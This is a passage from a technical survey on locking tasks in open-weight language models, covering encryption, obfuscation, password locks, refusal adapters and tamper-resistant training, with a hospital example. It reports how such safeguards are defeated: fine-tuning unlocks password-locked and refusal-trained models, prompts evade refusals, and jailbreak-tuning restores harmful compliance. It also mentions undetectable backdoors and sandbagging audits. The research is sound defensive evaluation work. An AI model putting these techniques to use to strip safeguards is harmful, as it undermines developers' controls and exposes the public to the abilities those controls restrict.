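Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) removes the need for a permission check in the code the hospital runs. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the secret key. The hospital encrypts its question with a public key, runs the model, and gets an encrypted answer that only the developer can decrypt. The developer decrypts it if the hospital has a valid permission. The hospital can't bypass this control by deleting code, because it never has the unencrypted weights.

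A hospital could submit an encrypted weight and call it an answer, so before decrypting a value, the developer needs evidence that it came from running the model on the approved question.

Speed is the larger obstacle. Cheng and colleagues put the slowdown at 1,000 to 100,000 times and judge FHE infeasible for full-scale language models. Programs have since become much faster. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported running Meta's 8-billion-parameter model on 128 encrypted text tokens in 366 seconds, using one Nvidia H100 processor. An earlier way of arranging the encrypted data took 1,652 seconds on the same hardware. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for 128 encrypted tokens on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight.

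By a rough estimate, Fan and colleagues' program takes about 37,000 times as long as an ordinary run, and You and colleagues' takes about 9,000 times as long on a single processor. This assumes that an ordinary run over 128 tokens takes 10 milliseconds on an H100, which needs about 5 milliseconds to read the model's 16 gigabytes of weights from memory. Both slowdowns are within the range that Cheng and colleagues gave. The timings cover only one pass over a short prompt, and a model needs a further pass for each text token of its answer.

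They probably also understate the computing resources that the hospital's copy needs. Fan and colleagues protect a user's question from a server that holds unencrypted weights, so most of their multiplications involve one encrypted number and one unencrypted number. The hospital's copy has encrypted weights, so after the first layer both numbers are encrypted. Each multiplication then takes more computation, and the copy needs more storage.

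### The outlook for obfuscated neural networks

The second theorem requires iO "for the model class", which may be achievable. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) prove that neural networks can be obfuscated if iO exists for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. Their method converts the network into a circuit and back, and they call their constructions purely theoretical. Their main result is that whoever obfuscates a network can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect, even with access to every weight. A hospital that accepted an obfuscated copy would therefore have to trust the developer in a way that an ordinary copy does not require.

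Implementations of iO are at a very early stage. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO* reports on work by Machina iO, a research team at the Ethereum Foundation, in which obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. The team's 2026 roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, aims for inputs of at least 64 bits and lists the project as 10% complete. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 17 bits, so a 64-bit input would hold three tokens.

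Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, estimate that they have made one slow step of iO at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster, but they still call iO far from practical in the version revised in June 2026. The other steps are still too slow. By their estimates, the improved step now takes less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the total running time, so even if it took only a nanosecond, the total would be more than two million times the age of the universe.

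The security of these schemes is also unsettled, which faster hardware would not fix. Cini and colleagues note that the best-founded construction is not secure against quantum computers. The main alternatives use lattice mathematics, which many cryptographers expect to resist quantum attacks, but Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) write that all of these candidates rely on new, non-standard assumptions, many of them already broken. *Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE* presents attacks on several published versions of one such assumption, and *Diamond iO* relies on an assumption from the same family.

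### Private questions and rules about tasks

Even if all these difficulties disappeared and the hospital's copy had an unbreakable lock, the developer would still have to decide which questions to approve. It wants to approve medical questions and refuse programming ones, but it sees only h(x), and a good commitment to a question about kidney failure looks the same as one to a request for malicious code. The developer can count the hospital's questions and charge for them, but it can't sort them by task.

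If the hospital sends the question itself, the developer can apply its rule, but it also reads any patient records in the question. The OML proposal therefore contains a conflict, since it promises both private local use for hospitals and a way for developers to enforce their policies before the model answers. In one version of the encrypted scheme, Cheng and colleagues have the user upload the plain question to the developer for encryption, so they mark that scheme as not private. Refael and colleagues' split model also exposes the question, because their protocol gives it to both computers.

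As Cheng and colleagues define it, h depends only on the question, so the developer could compute h for a million likely questions and look for matches. This would reveal common medical questions and common programming exercises. To prevent this, the hospital has to mix a random number into the commitment and give the model that number along with the question.

The hospital could label each request "medical" or "programming". This protects the records but, like a license, requires the developer to trust the hospital to be honest.

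A zero-knowledge proof could make the label trustworthy. *Decentralized FHE Computer* describes such a proof as validating a statement without revealing the underlying data. The developer would publish a classifier, and the hospital would prove that the classifier accepts the question inside its commitment as medical. The developer would learn nothing else about the question.

The proof would be only as reliable as the classifier. The hospital needs its own copy of the classifier to construct proofs, so it can test different wordings in private. If the classifier wrongly accepts one disguised programming request in a thousand, an automated search will find an accepted wording after about a thousand attempts, and the developer will see only that one. A host who runs a classifier on its own servers can notice the failed attempts and retrain it. Some requests also belong to both tasks, such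 as a program that extracts blood pressure readings from patient files, and a proof can't determine which rule should apply.

With working iO, the developer could put the classifier inside the obfuscated program, which would then answer medical questions and return noise for all others. The hospital would need no permissions and would send the developer nothing. A related design would use a decryption key that reveals only the result of one chosen computation, such as "run the classifier, then release the model's answer only if the question is medical". PSE began a series of articles on such keys for FHE in May 2026. Either design would resolve the conflict over privacy, but the hospital could still search for wordings that fool the classifier, and the computational overhead of iO or FHE would remain. Trusted hardware could run the same classifier with far less overhead, if both sides trusted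 the manufacturer.

The developer could also issue one key for each task instead of approving each question. The key would unlock the parts of the model that the task needs, and the developer would not need to see any questions. But the hospital could keep everything the key had unlocked, so the developer could no longer revoke access by withholding the next permission.

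## Locks in the prompt, in trained refusals and in serving code

The simplest key a developer could issue for a task is a secret phrase. The developer trains the model to program well only when the prompt contains the phrase, then sends the same weights to the software firm and the hospital but gives only the firm the phrase. Other schemes put the lock in adapters that make the model refuse, or in the code that runs the model. Their designers mostly had in mind people who can only send prompts, but the hospital can also retrain the model and edit the code.

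### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) used such locks to hide abilities in models, then tried to recover those abilities without the password. They wanted to know whether a check for dangerous abilities would find one that the model doesn't normally show.

For most tasks, they fine-tuned a capable model to do the task well and a much weaker model to imitate its answers, so that the weaker one made a genuine but poor attempt at each problem. They then trained the capable model on both sets of answers:

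- problem with the password → strong answer
- problem with no password, or a wrong one → weak answer

The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Of the examples with weak answers, 80% contained a wrong password, which taught the model to respond only to the right one. Without the right password, the finished model still writes programs, but it writes them badly.

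Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers.

| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitated | Correct examples needed to recover most of the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Often one |
| Mathematics problems | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Often one |
| Explaining errors in programs | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Few, but a gap remained |
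| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | A few hundred |

The gap on explaining errors nearly closed when the examples came from the strong model. Multiple-choice questions probably need more examples because each answer is a single letter, which carries less information than a whole program and is easier to memorize. One example can't teach a model to program, so the ability must have stayed in the weights.

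The hospital might be able to restore the model's programming ability without any correct examples, by letting it attempt problems, running the programs, and training it on the attempts that work. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the programming ability with this method, called reinforcement learning. It worked less well for mathematics, because a model imitating Pythia-1B solves so few problems that there is little success to reward. A developer could exploit this by training the locked model to produce random tokens instead of weak answers. In experiments, this blocked reinforcement learning but made learning from correct examples only slightly less efficient.

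Giving each task its own password doesn't help much either. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned on 512 examples from one locked subject, they usually recovered the other locked subjects too, even those with their own passwords. If the developer had locked both law and programming in the hospital's copy, fine-tuning on legal examples might also restore some programming ability.

Locking can also affect tasks the developer meant to leave available. Without the password, models performed badly even on a category of problem they had never seen during locking. A developer who locks programming would need to check that the model can still answer medical questions, and probably include good medical answers in the locking data.

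These locks may be weak partly because the developer adds them at the end of training. In a toy task, models that learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned it later. The total was still small, although these models had only 18 million parameters.

Password locks are also easy to undo in larger models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) restored full performance in password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B with one correct example of the hidden task. Examples of tasks on which the models weren't underperforming did not restore it, so the hospital probably wouldn't unlock programming by accident while fine-tuning on medicine. Taylor and colleagues warn that password locks may be easier to undo than other ways of hiding ability, which is a reason for a developer who wants a lock to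 choose another method. The warning is also a caveat for evaluators, who still use password-locked models as test subjects, as Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) do in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*.

### SudoLM: a key for an area of knowledge

*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar lock to control access to knowledge. Its main example is a model that answers medical questions only for licensed professionals. The key is ten random tokens in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message.

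Training uses pairs of answers, one detailed and one a refusal, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. For medical questions, the detailed answer is preferred if the key is present, and the refusal is preferred if it is not. The model should give the detailed answer to all other questions, with or without the key.

With this method, Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters made the right choice between answering and refusing at least 99.7% of the time. When given the key, their medical answers scored slightly higher than those of models fine-tuned on the same medical data without a lock. Scores on the MMLU exam fell by at most 1.3 points.

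A second experiment locked facts about 20 of 200 invented authors. The models chose correctly whether to answer 94.8% to 98.1% of the time, but a model that ignored the key and answered everything would have scored 90.9%, because most of the test questions were about authors who were not locked.

Liu and colleagues tested the lock with ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every time. Thirty guesses are too few to show much. The number of possible keys is better evidence that a key is hard to guess, since Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token keys.

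El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* that when the credential is part of the prompt, an adversary can fine-tune the model to show the locked behavior without knowing the credential, so the hospital would have no reason to guess it. They propose a key that rearranges the model's weights instead.

Even in a hosted service, SudoLM is hard to administer. It has only two levels of access and one fixed key, which all authorized users share. If any of them leaks it, the developer has to retrain the model to change the key, and copies of the old model still accept the leaked one.

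### Locket: an adapter for each refusal

*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) locks features without using a key. Its example is a chatbot company that sells features such as mathematics and database queries separately. The company's server already identifies each customer, so it can look up what the customer has paid for and attach adapters that make the model refuse to provide the features the customer hasn't bought. The original model stays unchanged. Eight features require eight adapters, whereas fine-tuning separately for every combination of locked features would require 255 models.

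Each adapter learns to answer questions about its feature with a fixed refusal. To make the refusal hard to evade, training searches for small disturbances to the model's internal state that would push it toward a useful answer, and teaches the adapter to refuse despite them. Training also penalizes changes to the model's behavior in ordinary conversation.

Problems arise when the server adds several adapters together. Each one pushes the model toward refusing, and the combined push can be so strong that the model answers every question with "Sorry, sorry". He and colleagues therefore limit the combined strength in each layer:

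cap = τ × strength of the strongest single adapter

Strength here is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which an adapter's matrix can stretch an input. The developer chooses τ (tau), a number between 0 and 1, by testing. Suppose three adapters have strengths of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5 in some layer, their sum has a strength of 4.0, and τ is 0.8. The cap is 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6, so the server multiplies the combined adapter by 0.4 to bring its strength down to 1.6.

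He and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four features: mathematics, database queries, summarizing, and MMLU. The models refused every request for a locked feature, whichever combination of features was locked. Four methods of writing prompts to evade the refusals succeeded at most 5% of the time. The same methods succeeded up to 97% of the time against a password lock that He and colleagues trained for comparison, so a password may not stop even someone who can only send prompts.

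They report a loss of at most 7% on permitted features, measured in percentage points. In the worst case, Llama-3-8B's mathematics score fell from 28% to 21%, losing a quarter of its correct answers. They attribute this to overlap, since MMLU includes mathematics questions and the model had learned to refuse those.

The loss grows as the company locks more features. In a test with eight features, five of them MMLU subjects, locking everything except philosophy lowered the philosophy score from 49% to 34%. Guessing would give about 25% on these four-choice questions, so the model lost most of its advantage over guessing in the one subject it was allowed to answer. It also still answered some questions correctly in locked subjects, scoring up to 11%. The test is close to what the hospital needs, which is one permitted subject and many related subjects locked. Locket did better with fewer features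 on a larger model. With three features locked on Llama-3-70B, the MMLU score fell from 81% to 75%.

### K-OTG: scrambling the last step

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) puts the lock at the end of the model's calculation. The last layer produces a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which the model uses to score every possible next token. K-OTG scrambles this list unless the user has the right key.

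In a toy example, the hidden state is (4, 1, −2), the score for "aspirin" is the first number, and the score for "tractor" is the third, so the model chooses "aspirin". Reversing the list and flipping the sign of its new first number gives (2, 1, 4), so the model chooses "tractor". Anyone who knows the two steps can undo them and recover the original list exactly.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers. Khan's scramble applies three reflections as well as reordering the numbers and changing signs. The server uses a secret to derive a new scramble for each request. If the user has the right key, the server also undoes the scramble, so the answer should be the same whichever scramble is used. Khan tested each of six prompts with five scrambles, and the answers matched exactly.

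Khan also trains the model to output a block marker when the key is missing. The system has three roles, for general questions, programming and mathematics, each with its own key. The figures below are the share of prompts to which Llama 3.2 3B gave a useful answer suited to the role.

| Type of prompt | General key | Programming key | Mathematics key |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
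| Programming | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

On this model and the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B, the matching key worked for 91% to 96% of prompts and a wrong key worked for at most 10%. The keys separate the tasks fairly well, at least on these prompts.

It is much less clear how well the system preserves authorized performance. Khan kept the tests small enough to run within an hour on one graphics processor, with 20 items each for summarizing, mathematics and text prediction. With the key, Llama's mathematics accuracy was 67%, compared with 94% for the original model. The difference is only about five problems, and Khan expects it to shrink with more items. But each answer on a 20-item test counts for 5 percentage points, so a developer can't use such a test to check whether a copy stays within a tolerance of 2 points.

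The scrambling code also slows the model by 38% to 42%. Llama's speed fell from 23.3 tokens per second to about 13.7. Khan thinks a more efficient implementation would reduce the slowdown.

### Least-privilege models: limiting rank

The adjustable setting that Rauba and colleagues built for hosted models works by limiting the rank of a model's matrices. Most of a model's weights form matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. Rauba and colleagues rewrite a matrix W as a sum of simple pieces and let the host choose how many to use:

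W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Each piece is the product of a column of numbers b and a row a, so its rank is at most 1. At the maximum g, the sum of the pieces approximates the original matrix. Lowering g drops the later pieces from the sum, and the host can restore them for the next request by raising g.

Dropping pieces from an ordinary model damages it badly and unpredictably. To prevent this, Rauba and colleagues fine-tune the model at every training step at both full rank and a randomly chosen lower rank. When the model is in use, a monitor examines each request, an allocator chooses g, and an enforcer applies it.

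The main tradeoff is between accuracy and rank. In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues had Qwen2.5-0.5B decide whether a string of letters contained "aba". They compared several ways of choosing the rank and averaged the results over accuracy targets of 80%, 90% and 95%.

| How the allocator chooses the rank | Accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Always the maximum | 100% | 896 |
| One lower rank for all requests | 93% | 299 |
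| Start low, rise step by step while the model is uncertain | 90% | 178 |
| Start low, jump to the maximum if the model is uncertain | 90% | 353 |
| Always the minimum | 78% | 56 |

Raising the rank step by step kept 90% accuracy with a fifth of the full rank, but the model has to run again at every step. Jumping straight to the maximum rank needs at most two runs, but the average rank is twice as high.

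These allocators assign rank by difficulty, regardless of whether the task is permitted, so a hard programming question from the hospital would get more rank than an easy medical one. To control tasks, Rauba and colleagues searched for layers where a lower rank hurts performance in one subject but spares others. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, they could suppress chemistry, or chemistry and biology together, with little damage to other subjects. This is closer to what the developer wants, but the model is very small, and the subjects were sets of multiple-choice questions.

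Another experiment tested whether a lower rank removes an ability or only hides it. A model trained to check brackets was told to write a poem about the moon instead of answering. A probe could still read the right answer from the model's internal state at high rank but not at low rank, which suggests that the restriction removes the calculation while it is in force.

### When the hospital is the operator

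He and colleagues state that their customers can only send prompts and receive answers (black-box access). Khan assumes that nobody can bypass the scrambling code and that a trusted service handles the keys. Limiting rank works only while the host controls the setting. All three schemes need whoever runs the model to be honest.

The assumption is reasonable if the developer hosts the model, because the developer is then the operator. In that case, Locket looks like the best choice for selling features separately, as long as there are few of them and they don't overlap much. SudoLM could work if the server checked a doctor's license and inserted the key itself, so that no user saw the key. It would still need testing against prompts written to evade its refusals. Limiting rank gives a host some protection when other safeguards fail, because the model has fewer calculations available when it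 answers. Rauba and colleagues caution that clever prompting may still recover suppressed abilities.

K-OTG is harder to justify, even with an honest host. In normal use, the server returns the block marker to anyone without a key and doesn't run the model. An ordinary permission check would do the same without slowing authorized users by about 40%. The scrambling would help mainly if a fault let an unauthorized request past the check.

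An honest hospital whose license forbids programming could use the same locks on its own staff. Its IT department could attach Locket's programming adapter for everyone on the wards. This would stop most employees from breaking the license, but not an employee who administers the server.

None of these locks works if the hospital itself wants to use the model for programming. Locket leaves the original model intact, so the hospital can run it without the adapter. On He and colleagues' server, detaching an adapter took 0.02 seconds. The developer could merge the adapter permanently into the weights before delivery, but He and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning with white-box access can reactivate locked features. If the developer started from a public model such as Llama, the hospital can download the original.

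With K-OTG, the hospital can remove the scrambling code along with the permission check. It then has a model that Khan trained to answer when the key is in the prompt and to block when it isn't. This is essentially a password lock, and a few correct examples would probably unlock it.

With a least-privilege model, the hospital can raise g to the maximum. The developer could prevent this by deleting the later pieces of each matrix before delivery, but then it couldn't restore them for individual requests. The hospital would have to rebuild the missing ability by fine-tuning, which Rauba and colleagues accept may be possible.

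## Tests of safeguards trained into open weights

The password locks failed because a few correct examples were enough to restore the hidden ability. Tamper-resistant training is meant to prevent this. Before delivery, the developer suppresses the forbidden ability, then adjusts the weights to keep later fine-tuning from restoring it. The hospital would receive an ordinary file of weights, with no key to guess or code to delete, and its copy would stay bad at programming even after the hospital tried to retrain it.

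*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen such methods into two groups. Twelve are designed to stop the attacker's training from making progress. The other three, called self-destruction methods, let the forbidden ability return but are designed to make the model's general abilities collapse at the same time. Since the hospital can keep an untouched copy for medicine, self-destruction would protect the developer only if it also ruined skills that programming depends on, such as following instructions.

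### How TAR trains against an attacker

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is an early method from the larger group. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used it to suppress knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They treated each subject separately:

1. Scramble the model's internal representations of the forbidden subject, so that it answers questions about it at close to chance level.
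2. Simulate an attack by fine-tuning a temporary copy for 64 steps.
3. Measure how confidently the attacked copy predicts forbidden text, and calculate a change to the weights that would make it less certain.
4. Apply that change to the original model, together with a second change that preserves its behavior on ordinary text.
5. Discard the attacked copy and return to step 2, for 750 rounds in all.

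For biology, each round tries to lower this number:

4 × L_forbidden(weights after the simulated attack) + L_ordinary(weights before it)

L_forbidden is low when the attacked copy is uncertain about forbidden text, and L_ordinary is low when the model still handles ordinary text as it did before. The factor of 4 gives more importance to resisting the attack. An exact calculation would also have to trace how each original weight influences all 64 steps of the attack, so Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights.

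An earlier version of the training tried to make the attacked copy's predictions as wrong as possible. The model learned to disrupt only the attacker's first few steps, and the attacker quickly recovered. The training therefore aimed to make the predictions uncertain instead.

The finished models underwent up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The forbidden questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%.

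| Forbidden subject | Score without TAR | With TAR, before attacks | With TAR, average after attacks | Score on other subjects, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

Under the same attacks, models protected by earlier methods regained most of their biology knowledge, scoring 61% to 66%. But TAR lowered scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points. The developer in the hospital example tolerates a loss of less than 2 points in medicine, so TAR would probably exceed that limit even before anyone attacked the copy.

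### How TAR fared later

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of the original attacks on a released TAR model, running each five times with different random seeds. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought the biology score back to about 45%. The best of the five new runs of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to that of the unprotected model.

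Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR worked mainly by causing unusually large gradients in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which destabilized the attacker's training. More stable training reliably recovered most of the knowledge. If they are right, TAR still had a version of the weakness its designers had tried to remove.

Fine-tuning the model on text that TAR was supposed to leave alone, and that contained none of the forbidden material, also largely restored the biology score, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. An earlier release of the model scored above 45% without any fine-tuning when given the questions in a chat format. The later release corrected this but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions, which would be a serious fault in a hospital.

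### TamperBench

Researchers had mostly tested their defenses with their own attacks and measures, which made the results hard to compare. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen were ordinary Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The remaining five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released with a defense trained in, including a TAR model.

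The test covers nine kinds of tampering:

- fine-tuning on harmless data, either of all the weights or with an adapter (two kinds)
- fine-tuning on harmful data, either of all the weights, with an adapter, or in several languages (three kinds)
- "jailbreak-tuning", which trains the model to comply when a harmful request comes in a particular form (three kinds)
- disturbing the model's internal state while it runs, without changing the weights (one kind)

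An automated search tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. Hossain and colleagues measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. They measured usefulness with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They reported the most harmful result in which the model kept at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score, so a model that started at 45% had to score at least 40.5% after the attack.

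This limit matters because an attack can make a model compliant but incompetent. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B produced by full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

For every model, at least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74 within the limit. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models. It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.81 for ordinary fine-tuning with an adapter, so an attacker gains little from the more elaborate method. In smaller experiments, adapter training on 64 harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, so larger models were no safer.

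Of the five released defenses, TAR resisted attack best, lowering the worst-case harm score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, but TAR still scored only 24% under more lenient grading. The 10% limit excludes this loss because it is measured from the defended model's own score. TAR's lower harm score may partly reflect its general weakness, since a less capable model writes less convincing answers.

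The size of TAR's advantage also depends on which model scores the harm. With a second scoring model, the average harm score across malicious attacks was 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model. CRL, which trains a model to separate its internal representations of harmful and harmless requests, preserved the model's general abilities but gave almost no protection against malicious attacks. It did better against harmless fine-tuning, with an average harm score of 0.26 afterward, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

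Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defenses and applied each to three models. Their version of TAR lowered the average harm score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Four other defenses left the score within 0.04 of the undefended model's on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The remaining two cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, yet attacks still brought the average harm score to at least 0.70.

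The defenses looked more useful against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted the settings of a defense called Booster to resist this attack, Qwen3-8B's harm score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every version they tried. A developer might reasonably use such a defense to stop an honest hospital from weakening a safeguard by accident, but Hossain and colleagues conclude that current models and defenses do not provide durable protection against deliberate tampering.

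### The cost of training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps fine-tuning a defended model. They applied six defenses to four models and fine-tuned each defended model at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. Each run consisted of three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 steps.

All 72 models were more harmful after the attack than before it, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 afterward, and the undefended one scored 0.528. The attack didn't always damage the model's general performance. For example, one defended Llama-2 model's harm score rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while its score on general questions rose from 45% to 54%.

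The VAA defense held on one model, Zephyr-7B, where harm never exceeded 0.069. But the defended model scored only 43% on general questions before the attack, compared with 66% for the undefended one. Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting only once, and they can't say whether VAA would have held under longer training.

These attacks are cheap. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim their defenses resist thousands of steps, but outside testers find that the best methods resist only several hundred. They estimate that thousands of steps cost tens of dollars, which is very roughly one cent per step, so several hundred steps cost a few dollars. At that rate, a defense would have to hold for about a million steps to raise the cost of an attack to $10,000. Each step costs more on a larger model.

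Few developers have published such tests. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families released between January and October 2025. They found no mention of tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tests of deliberate tampering. They caution that the developers may have done work they didn't report.

OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, describes how the company trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing, and in cybersecurity, with practice at hacking challenges. The resulting models were weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of biological risk. These tests measure how dangerous a model could become, rather than how well its safeguards hold, as TamperBench does. The potential danger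 may matter more to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because a failed safeguard does little harm if the ability it was meant to block is weak.

### What a fair test needs

A claim that a safeguard resists attack means little unless it specifies the limits on the attacker. Qi and colleagues compare this to the ratings of burglar-resistant safes, where TL-15 means that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. For a language model, the limits should cover training steps, examples, computing power and the number of settings the attacker can try. Testers should also measure the forbidden ability throughout the attack, as Zloczower and colleagues do, because a single measurement at the end can't show whether the defense was about to fail.

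The test also needs several kinds of attack, and the worst result matters more than the average because the hospital has to succeed only once. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 biology attacks in the version of the TAR paper they examined used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Testing only fine-tuning attacks is also too narrow, because Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that simpler methods also got harmful answers out of models protected by two defenses against fine-tuning.

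Tests need to measure the model's usefulness before the attack, to show how much the defense reduces it for an honest customer, and again afterward, to show whether the attacker has obtained a working model. If the task is programming, the second measurement should check whether the model's programs run, not whether it can still answer medical questions.

Two comparison models help interpret the result. The first is an undefended model under the same attack, which shows how long the defense delayed the attacker. The second is the model discussed earlier that was never trained on the forbidden task, such as one trained on filtered data as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). TamperBench makes only the first comparison, because it studies safeguards based on refusal. A check that takes less compute is to fine-tune the defended model on unrelated data, as Qi and colleagues did, because if the forbidden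 ability comes back, the defense had only hidden it.

### From harmful answers to programming

TamperBench and the tests with longer attacks measure whether a model gives useful answers to harmful requests. Most of the tested models already had the knowledge to answer and had learned to refuse. A hospital's copy trained to refuse programming tasks would similarly still know how to program, so there is little reason to expect its refusals to last longer. The hospital might also weaken them by accident while fine-tuning on its medical notes, as harmless fine-tuning did in TamperBench, although harmless fine-tuning did not unlock the password-locked models.

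TAR is a closer comparison for suppressing programming ability itself, because it targets a model's knowledge. Its failure is discouraging, but the tests used multiple-choice questions about weapons. Programming may be easier or harder to suppress, and none of these experiments tested that.

Plentiful training data makes the developer's position worse. Casper and colleagues are unsure how much the difficulty of finding suitable data limits someone who wants a harmful ability. For programming, though, the hospital can easily find data, since it can download enormous amounts of public code and check the programs its copy of the model writes by running them. A defense would have to withstand training on all of this data.

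Removing a refusal can take 64 examples, while teaching programming to a copy that never learned it takes far more data and computing. The results therefore don't show that such a copy would be equally easy to retrain. Plentiful code helps with both kinds of retraining, but the hospital would have to pay to teach the copy programming.

The hospital can also download another open-weight model that already programs well, while someone seeking weapons knowledge may have no such alternative. Suppressing programming in the developer's copy is therefore worthwhile only if that copy would otherwise program much better than the free alternatives.

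## SecNeuron: encrypting the neurons each task depends on

SecNeuron (Wang et al., 2025) uses encryption to make part of the model unreadable to the hospital, whereas tamper-resistant training gives the hospital the complete model and is meant to make that part hard to recover. The developer sorts the model's feed-forward neurons into groups according to the tasks that use them, encrypts each group with its own key, and sends every customer the same encrypted file. The hospital gets keys only for the groups that medical tasks use. Its software decrypts those neurons, deletes the others and runs what is left.

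### Choosing the neurons

To find out which neurons a task uses, the developer feeds the model sample text for that task and records each neuron's activation, the value that its function f produces. The importance of neuron n for task t is the average size of its activation, ignoring the sign:

I(t, n) = average of |activation of n| over the samples for t

Some neurons respond strongly to almost any text, and deleting them would damage medicine along with programming. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty based on whichever other task activates the neuron most:

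S(t, n) = I(t, n) − λ × (the largest I(u, n) for any other task u)

λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. The developer ranks the neurons by S and selects them from the top for as long as their combined score stays below a chosen share of the total. In a comparison with ranking by I alone, Wang and colleagues found that the penalty hurt locked tasks more and permitted tasks less.

Suppose a model has six neurons and two tasks, λ is 0.5, and the chosen share is 95%.

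| Neuron | Activation on medicine | Activation on programming | Score for medicine | Score for programming | Selected for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 8 | −2.5 | Medicine |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 | Medicine |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | Both |
| 4 | 2 | 7 | −1.5 | 6 | Programming |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | −1 | 5 | Programming |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Neither |

With negative scores counted as zero, the medical scores add up to 18. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 account for 17 of that, just under the 95% limit, and adding neuron 6 would exceed it. The same procedure selects neurons 4, 5 and 3 for programming.

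The developer then splits the two overlapping selections into groups that don't overlap and gives each group a key.

| Group | Neurons | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine only | 1, 2 | Anyone with permission for medicine |
| Programming only | 4, 5 | Anyone with permission for programming |
| Shared | 3 | Anyone with permission for either task |
| Common | 6 | Anyone with permission for any task |

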